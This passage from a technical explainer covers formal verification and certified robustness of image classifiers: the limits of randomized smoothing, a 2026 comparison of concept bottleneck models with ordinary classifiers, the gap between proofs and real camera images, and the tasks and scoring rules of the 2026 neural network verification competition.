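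The guarantee is also limited because the noise directions come from the seed image's neighbours and stay fixed while the proof considers other images in the region. If one of those images were itself the input, the system would look up that image's neighbours, use different noise and take a different vote. The guarantee doesn't rule out a different winning class in that vote.

### Does a layer of named concepts help?

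A *concept bottleneck model* first estimates a list of named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then derives the label from those alone. Such a model might be easier to certify against changes that people can describe. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared concept bottleneck models with ordinary classifiers built on the same network. Their generator had its own layer of concepts, so they could either add noise to its latent numbers or flip a concept directly. They used randomized smoothing to certify robustness to both kinds of change.

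The bottleneck model had no general advantage. On pictures of birds, the ordinary classifier usually had larger certified regions for latent noise, while for flipped concepts the bottleneck model's regions were about the same size as the ordinary classifier's or smaller. On a simpler task with ten classes, both models were too stable for the test to distinguish them. When the researchers attacked the models instead of certifying them, the bottleneck model did better against changes to the latent numbers but worse against changes to the concepts, which directly affect its choice of label.

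The set-up limits what we can conclude from this. Zhang and colleagues used only generated pictures on which both models agreed, and they took the shared answer as correct. Flipping several of a bird's 15 concepts may also well turn it into another species, so a label that survives five flips isn't necessarily right.

For changes to a few concepts, smoothing may not be the best tool. There are only 120 ways to flip one or two of 15 concepts, so a tester could render all 120 pictures and check the original classifier on each. That would give an exact answer, whereas the smoothed version needed 1,000 random samples for a statistical one.

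### The gap between the proof and the camera

Each guarantee in this section covers only the image changes that its definition of the manipulation allows. The homography proofs hold for a flat runway, the braking proofs for road images the GAN can generate, and the intervals in the gyoza example for a path through CLIP's embedding space. A proof can be correct and still not apply to a real change that falls outside these limits.

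No theorem about the network can close this gap, because it depends on what real cameras record, but a tester can measure it. For the runway classifier, the tester would move a real camera by up to 10 centimetres, take photographs and check whether each one lies between the proved lines, with some allowance for sensor noise that the proof would also have to cover. If 3,000 independent photographs all do, then by the rule at the start of this section, fewer than 0.1% of such photographs fall outside the lines, at 95% confidence. The proof rules out errors on the rest. Testing the classifier directly on the same 3,000 photographs would give the same 0.1%, so adding a proof is useful mainly when the camera measurement can be reused. After retraining, the engineers would have to prove the new network safe, but the measurement would still be valid.

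### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The tasks at the 2026 verification competition indicate what kinds of networks current tools attempt. Ladner and colleagues list the following tasks, among others. The last column gives the number of input values that may vary.

| Task | Parameters in the network | Varying inputs |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 on ImageNet, pixel changes | 138 million | Up to 150,528 |
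| ResNets on CIFAR-100, pixel changes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10, pixel changes | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Indoor objects, camera movement | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 5,376 |
| Generator that slants digits, joined to a classifier | 0.3 to 0.9 million | 792 |
| Generator of road scenes, joined to a distance estimator | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 |

The tools didn't solve all of these tasks, but the table still shows that size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The transformers have only two or three layers and are over a thousand times smaller than the standard ones used for photographs. They label only about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly and have to withstand changes of just one brightness level. Attention is as difficult for these tools as it was for the braking system.

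The last row is the most encouraging for semantic requirements. Its network can have 68 million parameters, but only five numbers vary: the distance to the car ahead and four latent numbers for the surroundings. With so few numbers varying, a verifier can divide their range into small boxes and check each one separately.

The camera movements in the fourth row are about a hundredth of a millimetre, or 0.00025 degrees. They may be this small partly because this task gives the verifier a separate range for each of the 5,376 pixel values. The values change together as the camera moves, but separate ranges also allow pictures in which they change independently. The homography method preserves some of the connection between pixels because its lines for all of them depend on the same camera movement.

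Verifiers are programs and can have bugs, so an announced proof may be wrong. Two of the competition's tasks are designed to catch such errors. One contains counterexamples placed where standard attacks are unlikely to find them, and the other consists of networks that encode logic puzzles with known answers. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one.

The organisers also had to tighten the rules for counterexamples. In earlier years an input could fall outside the permitted range by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a requirement, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the input has to lie exactly within the range, and the organisers' own check uses fixed versions of the software. They acknowledge that this doesn't fully settle the matter, because computers round their results. If an input is very close to a decision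 boundary, the order in which the software adds numbers can affect whether the input counts as a counterexample.
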